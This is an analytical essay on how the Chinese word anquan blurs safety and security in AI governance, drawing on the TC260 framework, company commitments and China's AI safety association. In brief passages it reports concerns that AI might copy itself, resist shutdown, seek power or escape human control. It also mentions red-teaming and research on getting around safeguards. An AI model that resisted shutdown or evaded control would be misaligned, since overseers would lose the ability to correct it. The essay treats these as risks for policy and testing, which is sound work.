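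Writers often narrow the meaning by adding another word. 网络安全 (network *anquan*) is cybersecurity, and 功能安全 (functional *anquan*) is functional safety in engineering. "AI *anquan*" is less settled. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report from CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, distinguishes it from network and data *anquan* because its risks take more forms and are harder to test for. A translator must still choose between the two English words. Two papers that share two authors and appeared in the same Chinese engineering journal show how arbitrary the choice can be. The English title of *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "security", while that of *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* (Li, Qi and Fang) uses "safety".

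| Chinese | Romanised | Usual English | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | *anquan* | Safety or security | Accidents, attacks and threats to the state |
| 安保 | *anbao* | Security | Guarding people, buildings and events |
| 对齐 | *duiqi* | Alignment | Matching a model to human values or intentions |
| 可控 | *kekong* | Controllable | A quality that official texts ask of AI, often beside *anquan* |
| 失控 | *shikong* | Loss of control | Systems that escape control, and sometimes dangerous knowledge that does |

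The Chinese terms for control are also ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defines *shikong* (loss of control) as a state in which an AI system cannot operate according to the goals people expected, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first half of that definition is close to misalignment, which most Western policy texts keep separate from loss of control. The centre also lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a type of *shikong*, though English-speaking specialists would call a terrorist's use of that knowledge misuse.

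The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on countries to make AI more controllable, reliable and fair. The word "controllable" doesn't specify who should have control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Chinese Communist Party's control.

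### Zhao's proposal

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In May 2026 Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, asked his Chinese colleagues to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security (Zhao 2026, *此安全非彼安全*, "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"). Chinese diplomats already use *anbao* in this sense. In Peru, for example, the Chinese embassy, the national police and an association of Chinese companies set up a joint *anbao* mechanism to protect people and projects.

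Zhao opened with the renamed British institute, which kept its initials when "Safety" in its name became "Security". He borrowed a rule of thumb from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the system. The two affect each other, and engineers have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". The slogan becomes a tautology if both adjectives are translated as *anquan*.

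His main example is a self-driving car whose makers argue they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the check on remote software updates and changes how readily the car reacts to what it sees. This is a security threat, but it defeats the safety argument. Zhao worries that if Chinese reviewers call everything an *anquan* problem, they may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not who might attack the car or how its makers verify updates.

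Zhao considered three objections and took most seriously the one that the change comes too late, since *anquan* is fixed in laws, standards and the names of university subjects. He replied that writers could keep the official names and use *anbao* in new papers, textbooks and glossaries. He also thought the official use of *anquan* made the change more urgent, because an ambiguity is harder to fix in forms and databases than in conversation. If *anbao* doesn't help, he expects people to stop using it.

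Zhao answered the objection that *anbao* sounds like a word for guards by pointing out that "firewall" and "sandbox" also came from outside computing. The last objection was that safety and security are too closely connected to separate. He compared them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which doctors distinguish even though each affects the others.

Zhao supports the proposal with examples but has no data on how often the shared word causes mistakes. The proposal also wouldn't settle whether political censorship is a matter of safety or security. A chatbot that criticises the party affects its surroundings, which makes it a safety problem by the rule of thumb. But Zhao also describes security as protecting "social order", which would make the same chatbot a security problem. People who disagree about whether the criticism is harmful at all would still disagree, whichever word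 was used.

Other languages have similar difficulties. German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, and German engineers often borrow the English words when they need to be exact. French has *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but their meanings vary by industry. In aviation *sûreté* means protection against attack, while in nuclear power it mainly means preventing accidents. The overlap in Chinese matters more for AI policy because the regulator that writes the *anquan* rules also controls political content.

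### One framework in two languages

In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* with an official English version. The committee's name and the framework's title both contain the word *anquan* in Chinese, but in English the name uses "Cybersecurity" and the title uses "Safety". Further translation choices of this kind appear throughout the framework.

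| Official English wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Equal emphasis on development and security" | A general principle of Chinese policy |
| "Safety and security risks" | All the risks in the framework |
| "AI's inherent safety risks" | Bias and errors, but also stolen models, poisoned data and back doors |
| "Supply chain security" | Foreign export restrictions on chips, software and tools |
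| "Information and content safety" | False or harmful content, including threats to "ideological security" |
| "Economic and social security risks" | Errors by AI in cars, medicine, finance and energy |

The translators seem to have used "safety" for AI in general and "security" where English already had a set phrase, such as "national security". Zhao would sort the risks by cause, but the translators did not. Deliberate attacks on a model come under "safety", while a medical system's mistaken diagnosis is one of the "security threats to users' personal safety". An English reader who looked for dangers from attackers only under "security" would miss many of them.

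In its entry on supply chains, Beijing's framework counts export restrictions by "certain countries" among AI's inherent safety risks. The category is wide enough to include chip controls that an American official might defend as a security measure.

Version 1.0 had only a short passage on loss of control, which it classed as an ethical risk. The passage warned that AI might one day copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, in September 2025, covered loss of control in more detail. According to Sheehan and Singer, a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep the final decision. The framework also recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says version 2.0 grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious.

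Version 2.0 also kept the older concerns. In China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described its aims as national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A Chinese official can present all three as *anquan*, but many American or British readers would assign them to different agencies, and some would object to social stability as an aim.

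Neither version is binding, but Chinese regulators can turn such guidance into standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. The standards finished by October 2025 included rules on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this that the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, so its passages on catastrophe are meant for more than diplomacy.

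### Two readings of the December 2024 commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of commitments on AI *anquan*. The English version used both words, "AI safety and security". The companies promised to test their models, including by red-teaming.

When AI companies made commitments at a summit in Seoul that May, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. An industry alliance guided by the Chinese industry ministry then persuaded far more companies to sign a Chinese text. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this text as a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk.

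Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, answered in July 2025 that readers should interpret the commitments in light of the standards Chinese companies must meet. Those standards require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing its chatbot and to update it at least monthly. They list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity.

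A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a possible threat to national unity. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Alibaba's named some programmes but also promoted official ones. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's recommended none and praised the government's work, which made their answers safer when judged by the sample questions.

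Colville's best evidence is that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. The companies therefore knew what the regulator meant by *anquan* when they signed, but they may also have meant other things by it. A company can censor its chatbot because the law requires it and also worry that a future model will help someone make a weapon. Some of the listed risks are also familiar outside China. An earlier version of the requirements included algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

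Singer's evidence has the opposite weakness. A voluntary promise is easy to make, and signing one doesn't show that a company tests for catastrophic risks. The required question bank is also a poor way to test for them, because it checks a model's answers. To find out whether an agent would copy itself or resist a shutdown, testers have to give it tools and watch what it does.

Colville and Singer disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Colville thinks dialogue on catastrophic risks is worthwhile. Singer, writing with Sheehan three months after Colville, acknowledged that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules and was likely to remain a priority. They still disagree about whether the newer concern with catastrophe will also lead to binding rules.

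### A counterpart to the safety institutes

Several Chinese scientists feared catastrophe for years before they had an institution to represent them. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" by a more powerful new species if they did nothing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, these scientists and their allies began to want a Chinese one.

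In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. It listed this goal alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, without saying which AI risks it meant. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A provincial official then wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, that the goal required research on "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models. Because the leadership had used such a broad term, he could present work on frontier models as part of party policy.

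The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its founders connected universities, government-backed laboratories and institutes under the industry ministry instead of creating a new agency. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that the association had its own budget or staff, or tested models itself. Its main function was to represent China abroad.

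The founders adjusted the name for each audience. In English "safety" comes before "development", but in Chinese "development" comes first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the different order stressed safety to foreigners and growth at home. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network", and the founders may have chosen "association" in English to avoid confusion with the international network of safety institutes.

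The association's launch document has similar differences. Its English text mostly translates *anquan* as "safety", but the fifth proposal calls for "AI security research networks". The third proposal also differs between the two languages, though not over *anquan*. The English calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may threaten human existence, while the Chinese calls only for early warnings about them. A threshold would commit governments to more, because they would have to agree on where to set it.

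### Cooperation or hidden disagreement?

The shared word cannot explain why the association appeared in 2025, since *anquan* had been just as ambiguous for decades. Singer and colleagues attribute it more to well-connected scientists, the example of Bletchley and the government's wish to take part in international discussions. The ambiguity probably made the scientists' task easier. They could take a concern about extinction to officials already responsible for *anquan* before anyone decided whether it was a matter for engineers or for the police.

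A report from January 2026 shows that foreign ideas about alignment have reached people who work for China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The report's four authors come from that ministry, the industry ministry, CAICT and the industry alliance, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. The four cite German research on getting around a model's safeguards and warn of lapses in value alignment. Ding translates the *anquan* in the report's title as "safety/security", but elsewhere he picks one word, as in "AI security risks" and "AI Safety benchmark".

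Reports have added concern about misaligned AI, but published tests have not consistently covered it. In April 2024, CAICT's safety benchmark included whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Ding notes that its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Hallucination was also the only part of the benchmark mentioned in what he had read of the January 2026 report.

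Foreign partners face the same problem when they move from statements to tests. Suppose a British and a Chinese institute agree to test a chatbot's *anquan*, and the chatbot refuses every request for help with weapons but answers every question about Taiwan frankly. The British institute would pass it, but China's regulator would fail it. The institutes could still agree to test only for weapons and hacking if they listed those topics instead of using the general term.

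There are political obstacles too. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's members, on a trade blacklist. But Singapore has worked with the academy on red-teaming, so joint technical work is possible where governments want it.

The association may not remain China's main representative. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international body, WAIO, would take over that role and speak for China and its allies, including at the United Nations. The Chinese regulator would keep its own rules at home. Foreign researchers could then find it easier to agree with Chinese diplomats on a statement about *anquan* than to influence the tests that Chinese companies have to pass.
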